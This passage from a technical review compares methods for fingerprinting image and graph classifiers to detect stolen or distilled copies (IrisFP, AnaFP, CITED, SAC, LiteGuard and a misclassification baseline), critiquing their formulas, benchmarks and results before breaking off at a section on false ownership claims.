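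To choose the best groups, Geng and colleagues test them on nine stolen and nine independent models. The stolen models are fine-tuned, distilled or adversarially trained. For each group, they calculate the average matching rate and standard deviation among the stolen models (μ_V and σ_V) and among the independent ones (μ_I and σ_I). They keep the 40 groups with the largest difference between the averages, relative to the spread:

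(μ_V − μ_I) / √((σ_V² + σ_I²)/2)

Each group also gets its own threshold:

θ = (μ_V/σ_V + μ_I/σ_I) / (1/σ_V + 1/σ_I)

Suppose stolen models match 80% of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and independent models match 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The threshold is then 40%, which is two standard deviations from each average, so a suspect must match at least two of the group's five inputs to pass the group. The owner accuses the suspect if it passes enough of the 40 groups. Requiring it to pass 45% to 50% of them gave the best accuracy in the tests.

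Experiments with parts of the method removed suggest that the position of the points matters less than how the owner selects them, groups them and sets thresholds. On CIFAR-10, points near many boundaries had an AUC of only 0.691 on their own, hardly better than IPGuard's 0.675. Selecting the best of them raised the AUC to 0.748. Adding groups with a common threshold raised it to 0.812, and the full method, which uses separate thresholds, reached 0.893. Applying selection and separate thresholds to IPGuard's points would show how much the new position adds.

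With the total fixed at 200 queries, the AUC also depended on how the queries were divided into groups. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, ten groups of 20 inputs gave an AUC of 0.842, 40 groups of five gave 0.916, and 100 groups of two gave 0.872. Inputs in one group come from the same small region, so too few groups test too little of the boundary. In the case for which Geng and colleagues give figures, raising the total from 200 to 800 queries improved the AUC by less than one percentage point, as one would expect when the answers are correlated.

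### IrisFP's results

Each AUC in the overall column combines six kinds of stolen model, including copies that were only pruned and copies that were fine-tuned after pruning or after random noise was added. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/16 from public weights.

| Source and image collection | Overall | Fine-tuned copy | Distilled model | Copy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
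| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.616 | 0.929 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.758 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.940 | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.816 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | 0.937 | 0.983 | 0.811 | 0.886 |
| MobileNet-V2, Fashion-MNIST | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.860 | 0.960 |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 0.876 | 0.983 | 0.683 | 0.577 |
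| MobileNet-V2, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.934 | 0.979 | 0.883 | 0.863 |
| ViT-B/16, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.960 | 0.656 | 0.939 |

IrisFP had the highest overall AUC of the five methods in every case, and it recognised fine-tuned copies reliably. Its AUC on distilled models ranged from 0.616 to 0.927. For models distilled from the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Geng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.805 for adversarial trajectories and 0.616 for IrisFP, their own method.

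Results for adversarial training were also mixed, even though the owner's stand-ins included adversarially trained copies. The AUC was 0.978 for the MobileNet-V2 trained on CIFAR-10, but 0.577 for the one trained on MNIST and 0.545 for a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of this variation is noise. Geng and colleagues' six scores for different kinds of stolen ViT average 0.850, but their overall column lists 0.887. The two figures should agree if the groups are the same size and are compared with the same independent models.

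Neither paper compares AnaFP and IrisFP directly, and their separate results for distilled versions of a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 are weak evidence that IrisFP is much better at recognising surrogates. IrisFP had an AUC of 0.927 and AnaFP had 0.596, but trajectories, which both papers tested, also had a much higher AUC in the IrisFP paper (0.899) than in the AnaFP paper (0.561). Both papers describe distillation in the same way, so something else in the experiments must have made detection easier in the IrisFP paper. One known difference is that the AnaFP tests used independent models with ten architectures, while the IrisFP tests used six.

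In both papers, the distilled models learned from the source's full probabilities, so the scores may be lower for surrogates trained only on labels.

### A new task, or a thief who knows the scheme

Both methods assume the stolen model still performs the original task. If the thief changes the list of classes, IrisFP can use only the fingerprint inputs whose labels remain, and Geng and colleagues expect it to do worse as fewer labels overlap. AnaFP needs class boundaries, so it can't be used on a model that outputs a continuous number. *Fingerprinting Pre-trained Encoders under Arbitrary Downstream Fine-Tuning via Adversarial Shifting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers thieves who steal an encoder and adapt it to tasks the owner can't predict. Its fingerprint uses the encoder's internal features, which Xu, Wang and colleagues regard as more stable than labels.

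Neither AnaFP nor IrisFP was tested against a thief who knew how the owner had made the fingerprint. Geng and colleagues assume that the owner keeps the inputs secret, and the stolen models in both papers were modified only in general-purpose ways. The high scores on adversarially trained copies are therefore evidence that the fingerprints survive that training, but not that they would survive changes chosen to defeat them. Geng and colleagues show that their altered images look much like the originals to a person, but they don't measure whether software could pick out the owner's queries, which Lukas and colleagues did measure for conferrable examples.

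## CITED: boundary signatures for graph neural networks

IPGuard, AnaFP and IrisFP all make their fingerprint inputs by altering images, and a thief can look for the alterations. *CITED*, which appeared in February 2026, instead uses a "signature", a set of real data points that the source model classifies with little confidence. The method is for graph neural networks, which usually classify the members of a network of connected items.

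### Classifying the nodes of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In Cora, a standard test collection, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper comes with 1,433 numbers that describe it, and the classifier must assign it to one of seven subjects.

A graph neural network classifies a node using its neighbours' features as well as its own. In a simple version, each layer averages the features of a node and its neighbours, multiplies the average by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. After two layers, each node has an embedding that depends on every node up to two edges away. A final layer turns this embedding into one logit per class.

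On a fixed graph, customers ask about nodes that already exist, so the owner can't easily create one at a chosen distance past the boundary. The owner can only rank the existing nodes and keep those closest to the boundary.

### Choosing the signature

CITED first gives every node a boundary score. If p is the class with the highest logit and q the class with the second highest, the printed formula is

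ReLU(z_q − z_p) − λH

Here λ is a constant and H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The 10% of nodes with the lowest scores become the boundary nodes.

As printed, the first term does nothing. Since z_p is the highest logit, z_q − z_p is never positive, and ReLU turns it into zero. Only the entropy ranks the nodes, and with more than two classes it can disagree with the logit margin:

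| Node | Predicted probabilities | Logit margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Second | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.29 | 1.09 |

The first node lies exactly on the boundary, but the second has the higher entropy and therefore the lower score. The order of subtraction is probably a misprint. With z_p − z_q, nodes with a small margin and high entropy would score lowest, which fits the stated purpose. The experiment code may well use that order.

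The owner then adds nodes that resemble the boundary nodes. For each remaining node, the method calculates three quantities:

- m, the distance from its embedding to that of the nearest boundary node with the same predicted class
- t, the difference between its predicted probabilities and those of such a boundary node, adjusted for how confident each prediction is
- h, the share of its neighbours that the source assigns to a different class

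After rescaling, these give the signature score, m + α₁t − α₂h, where α₁ and α₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1. A node with m = 0.1, t = 0.2 and half of its neighbours in other classes scores −0.2. Another with m = 0.4, t = 0.3 and no neighbours in other classes scores 0.7. The first is the better candidate, because the signature consists of the boundary nodes and the 20% of remaining nodes with the lowest scores.

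If the two percentages work as described, the signature contains 28% of the graph, or about 758 nodes in Cora. That is many more queries than IPGuard's 100, but selecting the nodes took only about 0.05 seconds on each graph, and the owner doesn't have to train any stand-in models. On Cora, choosing signatures by the second quantity, t, alone worked almost as well as using all three quantities. When signatures were compared by label, the ARUC (the measure from the IPGuard paper of how widely a threshold can vary) was 0.536 for t alone and 0.549 for all three.

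After choosing the signature, the owner fine-tunes the source for 50 rounds using the original task's labels, which makes the signature less like an ordinary fingerprint. *CITED* says in its introduction that the method doesn't rely on further training to embed input-output pairs, but later describes fine-tuning the signature nodes in its experiments. This fine-tuning could work against the owner, because true labels correct some of the mistakes that distinguish the source from independent models.

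### Comparing labels or embeddings

If the suspect returns labels, the owner uses the matching rate on the signature nodes. Some services instead return embeddings for customers to use in their own models. For such services, *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2023) had already proposed a fingerprint that compares the suspect's embeddings with those of the source and of independent models. CITED needs only the source's embeddings for comparison, and measures the 2-Wasserstein distance between them and the suspect's.

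This distance treats each model's embeddings as a cloud of points and asks how far one cloud has to move to become the other. With n points in each, a₁ to a_n and b₁ to b_n, it is

W₂ = √(the smallest possible average of ‖aᵢ − b_j‖²)

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing each a with a different b. Suppose the source gives three nodes the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3. A suspect that gives them 2, 3 and 5 is at a distance of 2, although it has only shifted every point by the same amount. A suspect that gives them 1, 3 and 0 is at a distance of zero, although no node has the embedding it had in the source. The measure ignores which node each point belongs to, and that is a strange thing to discard when the owner has chosen the nodes so carefully.

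It also depends on the coordinates a model uses. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, point out that someone can rotate a surrogate's embeddings, or change their number of dimensions, without making them less useful, and direct comparisons then stop working. They instead look for inputs where slightly changing a node's features in a chosen direction leaves the source's embedding almost unchanged. If the embedding doesn't change, no smooth transformation of it will change either, so a faithful surrogate should show the same lack of response even after its owner has disguised the coordinates.

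### Why a surrogate might inherit the signature

The argument for the signature depends on how thieves choose their queries. A thief learns little from querying a node that the source classifies with near certainty, because another model would give much the same answer, but querying an uncertain node helps locate the boundary. *CITED* therefore assumes that thieves prefer to query near the boundary and that their surrogates learn the source's answers there. Thieves have no similar reason to query a watermark's secret inputs, so their surrogates may not learn the source's answers to those inputs.

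Not every thief behaves this way. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of attacks and defences for graph networks, describes three strategies: querying at random, choosing informative inputs, and generating artificial graphs. Only the second clearly fits the assumption. Even the thief simulated for CITED chooses just 20% of its queries from the most ambiguous nodes and the other 80% at random. CITED's main experiments keep this mix fixed, so they don't show whether detection depends on it. A real thief would also have to find the ambiguous nodes first, perhaps with a preliminary surrogate, because it can't see the source's probabilities for a node before querying it.

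### What the theorems cover

The theorems in *CITED* treat the surrogate as the source model with a small random change added to each layer's weights. In a network with L layers, the change to a layer can be at most 1/L of the size of that layer's weights, and the changes must average zero and be independent of one another. That could describe a lightly modified copy, but not a surrogate, which starts from its own random weights and may have a different architecture, in which case there are no corresponding weights.

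For labels, the theorem concerns a node with logit margin γ in a task with C classes. If σ measures the overall scale of the random change, then

P(same label) ≥ 1 − (C − 1)e^(−γ²/8σ²)

This bound is weakest on the nodes that the signature contains, because they are close to a tie and so have a γ near zero. With Cora's seven classes, the bound is below zero, and therefore uninformative, unless γ is more than about 3.8σ. To guarantee agreement 95% of the time, γ has to be about 6.2σ. The theorem therefore supports choosing nodes far from the boundary, where independent models would also agree with the source.

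The theorem for embeddings can't be right as printed. It uses an earlier result that the change in weights moves an embedding by at most some distance Δ, and then states that, for any smaller distance d,

P(movement < d) ≥ 1 − e^(−(Δ − d)²/2σ²)

With Δ = 4 and σ = 1, the formula gives a probability of at least 98.9% that the embedding moves by less than 1, but only at least 39% that it moves by less than 3. As d shrinks towards zero, the guarantee rises to 99.97%, which would mean that a random change to the weights almost always leaves the embedding unchanged. The proof wrongly assumes that a movement below Δ − d must also be below d. The earlier result, that small changes in weights cause limited changes in embeddings, doesn't depend on this step.

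Neither theorem covers independent models. *CITED* assumes, citing IPGuard and GROVE, that these models differ from the source near its boundary, so the theorems do not protect against false accusations.

### Results on seven graphs

The experiments used seven graphs: three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two networks of products bought together (Photo and Computers) and two co-author networks (CS and Physics). Each source model had 15 surrogates and 15 independent models, spread over five architectures. The surrogates were trained on the source's logits or embeddings, never on labels alone, so the results for the owner's label-based test describe a thief who received more of the source's output than that test requires.

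The table gives AUCs for a source with the GCNII architecture. The last column shows whichever of three watermarks did best on that graph.

| Graph | Signature, embeddings | GROVE, embeddings | Signature, labels | Best watermark, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.939 | 0.502 |
| CiteSeer | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.999 | 0.594 |
| PubMed | 1.000 | 0.576 | 0.985 | 0.493 |
| Photo | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.757 | 0.501 |
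| Computers | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.486 |
| CS | 1.000 | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.705 |
| Physics | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.855 | 0.570 |

The perfect embedding scores are less impressive than they look, because the thief trained each of these surrogates to reproduce the source's embedding coordinates. Two independent networks would not be expected to share coordinates, even if they classify every node alike. The distance between clouds of embeddings may therefore separate surrogates from independent networks on almost any set of nodes, near the boundary or not.

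The label scores are the better test of a boundary signature, and they vary. On Photo, an independent model outscored a surrogate in about a quarter of pairs. Most of the watermarks' scores are around chance or below, so they were easy to outperform. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CITED, likewise found that several graph watermarks were reliable on the protected model but lost most of their signal in surrogates.

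With 15 independent models per source, even if a threshold fixed in advance cleared them all, the rate of false accusations could still be as high as 18% (the 95% upper limit). An ARUC from these experiments doesn't help an owner choose that threshold, because the calculation first rescales the scores across all the models in the test, and an owner with one suspect has no such group.

The signature usually did little harm to accuracy. For a source model with the common GCN architecture, accuracy on Cora was 82.3% with the signature and 80.4% with GROVE, which doesn't modify the model. On CS, the figures were 89.2% and 91.3%. Gains like the one on Cora may come from the extra training. *CITED* doesn't report whether the signature nodes used for fine-tuning included test nodes. If they did, part of the gain would be an artefact.

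In further tests, the thief extracted a surrogate and also pruned 30% of its weights, fine-tuned it on unseen data, or added random noise to the features of the queried nodes. The scores appear to be AUCs for labels.

| Graph | Ordinary surrogate | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Noisy queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.773 | 0.840 |
| CiteSeer | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.918 |
| PubMed | 0.987 | 0.892 | 0.907 | 0.887 |
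| Photo | 0.905 | 0.827 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Computers | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
| CS | 0.979 | 0.560 | 0.665 | 0.543 |
| Physics | 0.982 | 0.679 | 0.642 | 0.653 |

*CITED* describes the loss as slight. That is fair for the first five graphs, but on CS, two of the three changes reduced detection to near chance.

### Inherited boundary or remembered answers?

A surrogate could match the signature even if it inherited none of the source's boundary beyond the nodes the thief queried. The thief queries the same graph from which the owner took the signature, so the queries probably include some signature nodes. For those nodes, the surrogate has trained on the same answers that the owner later checks.

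*CITED* does not report the number of queries or the overlap, but we can estimate the overlap from the selection rules. We assume that the signature contains 28% of the nodes and that the thief's ambiguous nodes come from the top of the same ranking as the owner's boundary nodes.

| Share of the graph queried | Share of the signature among the queries |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 64% |

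An overlap of 35% could be enough to produce a perfect AUC. Suppose independent models match the source on 67% to 73% of the signature, while a surrogate matches it on 95% of the nodes it was trained on and 70% of the others, no better than an average independent model. The surrogate's overall rate is then 0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 70%, or about 79%, which is higher than any independent model's.

Memorized answers are still evidence of copying, especially if they are wrong, and on a fixed graph a thief may have no other nodes to query. But they would not help the owner against a thief who queried a different graph, or a part of this one with few signature nodes.

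The simplest check would be to report the matching rate separately for signature nodes inside and outside the query set. A high rate outside it would be much better evidence of an inherited boundary. It wouldn't completely rule out memorisation, because adjacent nodes share much of their input and a memorised answer for one node can affect the prediction for its neighbour. Zhao and colleagues keep the query nodes separate from the training, validation and test nodes, and they test for ownership on the surrogates themselves. Their benchmark would suit this check, but CITED is not among its 12 defences.

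*Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* (2026) avoids much of the problem by generating small graphs on which a stand-in surrogate and a stand-in independent model give very different outputs, much as Lukas and colleagues searched for conferrable images. A thief is unlikely to have queried those graphs, so a match on them can't easily come from memorized answers.

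One of CITED's own results also suggests that the method's success may not depend on the decision boundary. The method had an AUC of 1.000 on ZINC, a collection of molecules for which the model predicts a number instead of a class and so has no decision boundary. Surrogates may resemble their source in general, at least when they train on its detailed outputs.

### What the independent models were trained on

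Surrogates and independent models can also differ because they trained on different nodes. *CITED* defines an independent model as one that a third party trained on unrelated data, but reports only that the independent models in its experiments went through standard supervised training. They can't have trained on an entirely unrelated graph, because a network trained on PubMed, for example, takes 500 numbers per node and sorts nodes into three classes, so it couldn't process a Cora paper. Most likely they trained on the same graph as the source, though perhaps not on the same nodes.

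If the independent models were trained on the source's training nodes, the test is demanding in one respect, because models that share training data tend to agree. But the surrogates would then have learned from a different set of nodes, with more ambiguous ones, which could explain some of the difference in matching rates. To rule this out, an owner could train independent models on exactly the nodes the thief queried, using the true labels instead of the source's answers. Any remaining difference would have to come from those answers.

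## Do boundary points beat ordinary test inputs?

An owner could skip the search for boundary points and send the suspect ordinary photographs. Surrogates copy some of their source's mistakes, so shared mistakes on these photographs are some evidence of theft. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with more elaborate fingerprints and found that most of them did no better.

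Godinot and colleagues divide every scheme into three parts. The first is the owner's choice of inputs, which may be random images, images the source model misclassifies, adversarial examples or many variations of a few images. The second is a summary of each model's outputs, which either keeps the labels or probabilities unchanged or records how the model's outputs differ between inputs. The third is a rule for deciding whether the suspect model is stolen, usually by comparing the distance between the two models' summaries with a threshold. IPGuard, for example, uses adversarial examples, keeps the labels and counts how many match. Godinot and colleagues built about 100 new schemes by exchanging parts between four existing ones, and many of the new schemes did worse than the originals.

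### A baseline made of mistakes

The simple approach is the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH), named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are alike but unhappy ones differ. Classifiers that label an image correctly all give the same answer, but those that get it wrong can give different wrong labels. The owner picks a labelled image that the source misclassifies, for example from the source's test set, and sends it to the suspect. If the suspect gives the same wrong label, the owner counts a match. In practice, the owner repeats this with many images and applies a threshold.

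An exact copy always matches. For any other suspect, suppose the source has accuracy a, the suspect has accuracy b, and the two disagree on a share d of all images. Godinot and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen mistake of the source's will fail to match with probability at least

(d − (1 − b)) / (1 − a)

Suppose the source is right on 90% of images, the suspect is right on 92%, and they disagree on 12%. When they disagree and the source is right, the suspect is wrong, so these cases make up at most 8% of images. The other disagreements, at least 4% of images, fall among the 10% that the source gets wrong. The two models therefore disagree on at least 40% of the source's mistakes, compared with 12% of all test images.

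This explains why mistakes are more useful than random images, but the theorem treats every model that isn't an exact copy as innocent, including surrogates, so it doesn't show that surrogates repeat the source's mistakes more often than independent models do. Godinot and colleagues suggest making the test more reliable with a majority vote over several images. But if exactly 40% of the mistakes separate an innocent model from the source, the model matches on the other 60%, and a vote over many images will almost always flag it as stolen. The owner still needs independent models to set the threshold.

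### The baseline on copies and surrogates

Godinot and colleagues used two existing benchmarks, each containing source models, stolen copies of them, and unrelated models. ModelReuse contains classifiers for flowers and dog breeds. SACBench contains the CIFAR-10 models that Guan and colleagues built to test their fingerprint, SAC. The table shows the share of stolen models that each method detected with 100 queries, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of unrelated models. Quantized copies store their weights at lower precision. ModelDiff records how much a model's output changes when an image is turned into an adversarial example, and ZestOfLIME compares models' answers to many variations of each image.

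| Method | Quantized copy | Fine-tuned copy | Pruned copy | Surrogate, probabilities | Surrogate, labels | Surrogate, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 100% | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 100% | 100% | 86% | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% | 100% |
| Random images | 93% | 100% | 71% | 46% | 7% | 6% |
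| AKH | 100% | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% | 92% |

IPGuard and the baseline performed almost equally on modified copies, but the baseline caught nearly four times as many surrogates trained on labels as IPGuard did. This is a fair criticism of IPGuard, but not of every boundary method, since Godinot and colleagues did not include conferrable examples, which are meant for surrogates.

In the last column, the baseline caught twice as many adversarially trained surrogates as ordinary ones, even though adversarial training should make a surrogate harder to recognise. This is probably because the adversarially trained surrogates all came from SACBench, the easier benchmark, while the ordinary ones came from both benchmarks.

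### Why the benchmarks are too easy

Even random images were enough to recognise every fine-tuned copy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that tests on exact, quantized and fine-tuned copies can no longer show which fingerprint is better. Putting these copies and surrogates into one overall score also mixes two different problems, because altering a stolen file takes a thief far less work than training a new network.

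To see why SACBench was easier, the researchers measured how often each suspect disagreed with its source on inputs the source misclassified. The rates for stolen and unrelated models were well separated on SACBench but overlapped considerably on ModelReuse. The SACBench models also varied less, so a method might do well on them and fail on a more varied group. SAC did especially well on SACBench, which its own developers built.

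The 5% limit on false accusations is also rough, because Guan and colleagues trained only 20 independent models, and 5% of 20 is one model. A different set of 20 could easily have led to a different threshold and different detection rates.

### Newer boundary methods against the baseline

Yang and colleagues included the baseline in their tests of AnaFP, which calculates how far past the boundary each input should lie. The figures below are AUCs.

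| Stolen models | IPGuard | AKH | AnaFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all kinds | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled only | 0.559 | 0.616 | 0.756 |
| CIFAR-100, all kinds | 0.725 | 0.802 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-100, distilled only | 0.461 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
| MNIST, all kinds | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.963 |
| MNIST, distilled only | 0.535 | 0.765 | 0.792 |

AnaFP's overall lead is large, but most of it comes from modified copies. On distilled models, it is clearly ahead only on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, the baseline takes 20 seconds to prepare and AnaFP takes 33 minutes, so an owner worried mainly about distilled models may gain little from the extra preparation time.

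Geng and colleagues found much the same when they gave every method 200 queries. For all 11 source models, their IrisFP had a higher overall AUC than the baseline, which in turn had a higher AUC than IPGuard. But on models distilled from a ResNet-18, IrisFP's lead over the baseline was smaller, with AUCs of 0.927 against 0.858 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 against 0.844 on Fashion-MNIST.

Neither paper seems to have tested the baseline exactly as Godinot and colleagues defined it. The AnaFP paper describes it as using misclassified training images. A network trained for 600 rounds, like the source network in that paper, usually misclassifies few of its training images, and some of those may be mislabeled. The IrisFP paper describes adversarial examples made from misclassified images. That might explain why the baseline's AUC on adversarially trained copies was only 0.221 on CIFAR-100, when it had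 detected 92% of adversarially trained surrogates in the earlier study.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

SAC, short for sample correlation, does not ask whether the suspect gives the same answers as the source. It asks whether inputs that receive similar answers from the source also receive similar answers from the suspect. Suppose three pictures produce these probabilities for cat, dog and truck, in that order:

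| Model | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Surrogate | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Independent | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

The surrogate matches the source's label on only one picture and the independent model on two, so the usual matching test would wrongly rate the independent model as the more likely copy. SAC instead calculates the cosine similarity between each pair of outputs from the same model. This similarity is 1 when two outputs have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common.

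| Model | First and second | First and third | Second and third | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Surrogate | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

With n inputs, these similarities form an n-by-n table, C. The distance is the average difference between corresponding entries:

Σ |C_suspect − C_source| / n²

Each pair appears twice in the table, and each input's similarity to itself is 1. The independent model's distance is therefore 2 × (0.79 + 0 + 0.83) / 9, or 0.36. The surrogate is close to the source because both treat the first two pictures as alike, even though the surrogate's labels for them differ from the source's.

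Guan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the inputs. SAC-w uses images that the source model and a few surrogates trained by the owner all misclassify. SAC-m pastes part of one photograph into another and sometimes flips the result. It needs no extra models and took about four seconds to prepare for CIFAR-10, compared with 40 minutes for SAC-w.

Both versions worked where adversarial examples had failed. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 surrogates, SAC-w had an AUC of 1.00 and SAC-m 0.92, while IPGuard and conferrable examples were close to chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAC-w scored 0.92 and SAC-m 0.91. Guan and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a model harder to fool but doesn't much change which inputs it treats as similar.

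SAC can also test a copy that the thief has adapted to new classes, because it never compares the suspect's classes with the source's. Its AUC was 1.00 on such copies when the suspect returned probabilities. When the suspect returned only labels, the AUC fell to 0.0 for copies with all layers retrained, meaning that every innocent model looked more like the source than any stolen copy did. With labels alone, the similarities show little more than which inputs share a class. The AUC was 0.9 when the thief had retrained only the last layer. A thief would have little use for those copies, though, because on one new task they classified only 34% of images correctly, compared with 72% for independent models.

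Part of SAC's advantage comes from comparing similarities, whatever the inputs. With 100 ordinary images, SAC had an AUC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 surrogates trained on labels and 0.78 on those with adversarial training. IPGuard's scores were 0.81 and 0.54. The pasted images raised SAC's scores to 1.00 and 0.92, so the choice of inputs mattered too. But in the broader test by Godinot and colleagues, SAC missed 41% of the surrogates trained on labels.

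### Learning the inputs and the test together

In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) optimize the test inputs through training, without requiring them to lie near the boundary. Each input has its own small verifier, which multiplies the suspect model's outputs by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the input and the weights together so that stolen models score high and independent ones score low. The owner then averages the scores from 100 input-verifier pairs.

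An earlier method, MetaV, trains all the inputs together with one large verifier that processes all the answers at once. This creates a serious risk of overfitting, because there may be only a handful of models to train on and the detector can learn their accidental features. A LiteGuard pair for CIFAR-100 has 3,172 adjustable numbers: 3,072 for the image and 100 for the verifier. One hundred images trained together have 307,200, not counting MetaV's verifier.

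In the main test, LiteGuard had only the source model, one independent model, and checkpoints of each saved during training. Its AUC on new CIFAR-100 models was 0.936, compared with 0.676 for MetaV, 0.845 for adversarial trajectories and 0.708 for IPGuard. When groups of inputs shared a verifier, the AUC fell steadily, to 0.906 for groups of ten and 0.853 for groups of 50. Increasing the verifier from one layer to four also lowered the AUC, from 0.803 to 0.725 on a task that predicts properties of molecules.

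More training models also reduced the overfitting. On the molecule task, MetaV needed ten trained models in each group to reach an AUC of 0.849, while LiteGuard reached 0.858 with two. Conferrable examples had a similar problem with new independent models. An owner therefore has to test any learned fingerprint on separately trained models that weren't used to make it, not on snapshots from one training run.

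LiteGuard's verifiers use all 100 of the suspect's outputs, while IPGuard uses only a label, so LiteGuard's lead over IPGuard can't be attributed to its inputs alone. Distilled models were still difficult to detect. LiteGuard's AUC on them was 0.534 for a task that predicts a property of proteins and 0.786 for CIFAR-100, where trajectories reached 0.816.

### Do boundary points save queries?

The best argument for boundary points is that two models disagree more often there, so the owner needs fewer queries. Godinot and colleagues accept that adversarial examples need fewer queries than random images. But disagreement is useful only if it separates innocent models from stolen ones. Suppose stolen models match at rate s and innocent ones at rate r, with p halfway between. If we put the threshold at p and want it to be two standard errors from each rate, the number of queries is roughly

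n = 16p(1 − p) / (s − r)²

In IPGuard's original CIFAR-10 test, the lowest matching rate among modified copies was 71% and the highest among independent models was 9%, so about ten queries would be enough to tell the groups apart. When Lukas and colleagues tested IPGuard, the average rate was 17.61% for surrogates and 16.29% for independent models, so it would take about 13,000 queries. That estimate assumes all surrogates have the same matching rate. If their rates vary by more than the 1.3-point gap, no number of queries will separate the groups reliably.

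Ordinary images needed fewer queries than boundary points in a large test on modified copies. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) made 1,046 variants of 35 public ImageNet classifiers. Their method records only whether a model classifies each image correctly, then measures how well one model's pattern of right and wrong answers predicts another's. The table shows the share of variants detected at a threshold that flagged 5% of unrelated models.

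| Inputs | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary points (IPGuard) | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Random photographs | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% right and 70% wrong for the source | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Photographs on which known models disagree most | 95.2% | 97.6% |

With only 50 photographs in the 30/70 mixture, the detection rate was 83.4%, higher than IPGuard's with 200 points. However, Maho and colleagues replaced IPGuard's search with a faster attack, which may have put the points at the wrong distance from the boundary. Their variants also included randomized smoothing, where the service combines its answers to several noisy versions of each input. Boundary points did particularly badly against randomized smoothing, while the two methods did about equally well on pruned and lower-precision copies of the classifier.

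Godinot and colleagues compared methods at several query budgets. Most stopped improving after about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench, whatever kind of input they used. At the same budget, methods that use inputs the source model misclassifies did at least as well as those that use adversarial examples. IrisFP's lead at 200 queries shows that boundary points can still do better when the owner selects and groups them carefully, at least on modified copies. There is little evidence of a similar advantage on surrogates.

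### Mistakes may be boundary points too

The two approaches overlap, because an image that the source narrowly misclassifies may also lie near its boundary. Other misclassified images lie far from the boundary, because the source misclassifies them with high confidence or their official labels are wrong. The pasted images in SAC-m contain parts of two pictures, often from different classes, so some probably lie near a boundary too. CITED's signature nodes are also unaltered inputs near the boundary.

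The advice on choosing ordinary images also resembles the advice on boundary points. Maho and colleagues warn that every model gives the same answer to an easy image, while the answer to a very hard one is almost random and may change in a modified copy. Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from images the source model got wrong in one of their recombined schemes. This raised the share of stolen models caught on ModelReuse by about ten percentage points, so an owner can gain by combining mistakes with boundary points.

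To separate the effect of copied mistakes from that of closeness to the boundary, researchers could choose images with the same small margin, half classified correctly and half misclassified, and compare how well each half identifies surrogates. If the misclassified half did better, copied mistakes would matter more than closeness. If both halves did equally well, the baseline's success would be evidence for boundary fingerprints.

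Boundary points have a clearer advantage when the source rarely makes mistakes. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle nearly perfect classifiers. If a source is right 99.9% of the time, its owner needs about 100,000 labelled images to find 100 mistakes, but can make 100 boundary points from 100 images.

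## False ownership claims against independent models

The methods described so far assume that the owner is honest. But someone who wants damages or wants to harm a competitor could deliberately look for evidence that matches models nobody stole. Liu and colleagues made such false claims against six schemes, and every claim succeeded at the threshold they consider most sensible. Many later papers ignore this danger. Yang and colleagues' AnaFP paper and Geng and colleagues' IrisFP paper consider only an owner and a thief, and the owner both makes the fingerprint and decides whether it matches.

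### Accuser, suspect and judge

Liu and colleagues describe a dispute in which an accuser claims that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's source model, and a judge decides between them. The accuser's evidence is a set of labeled inputs, either a fingerprint or a watermark's secret images.

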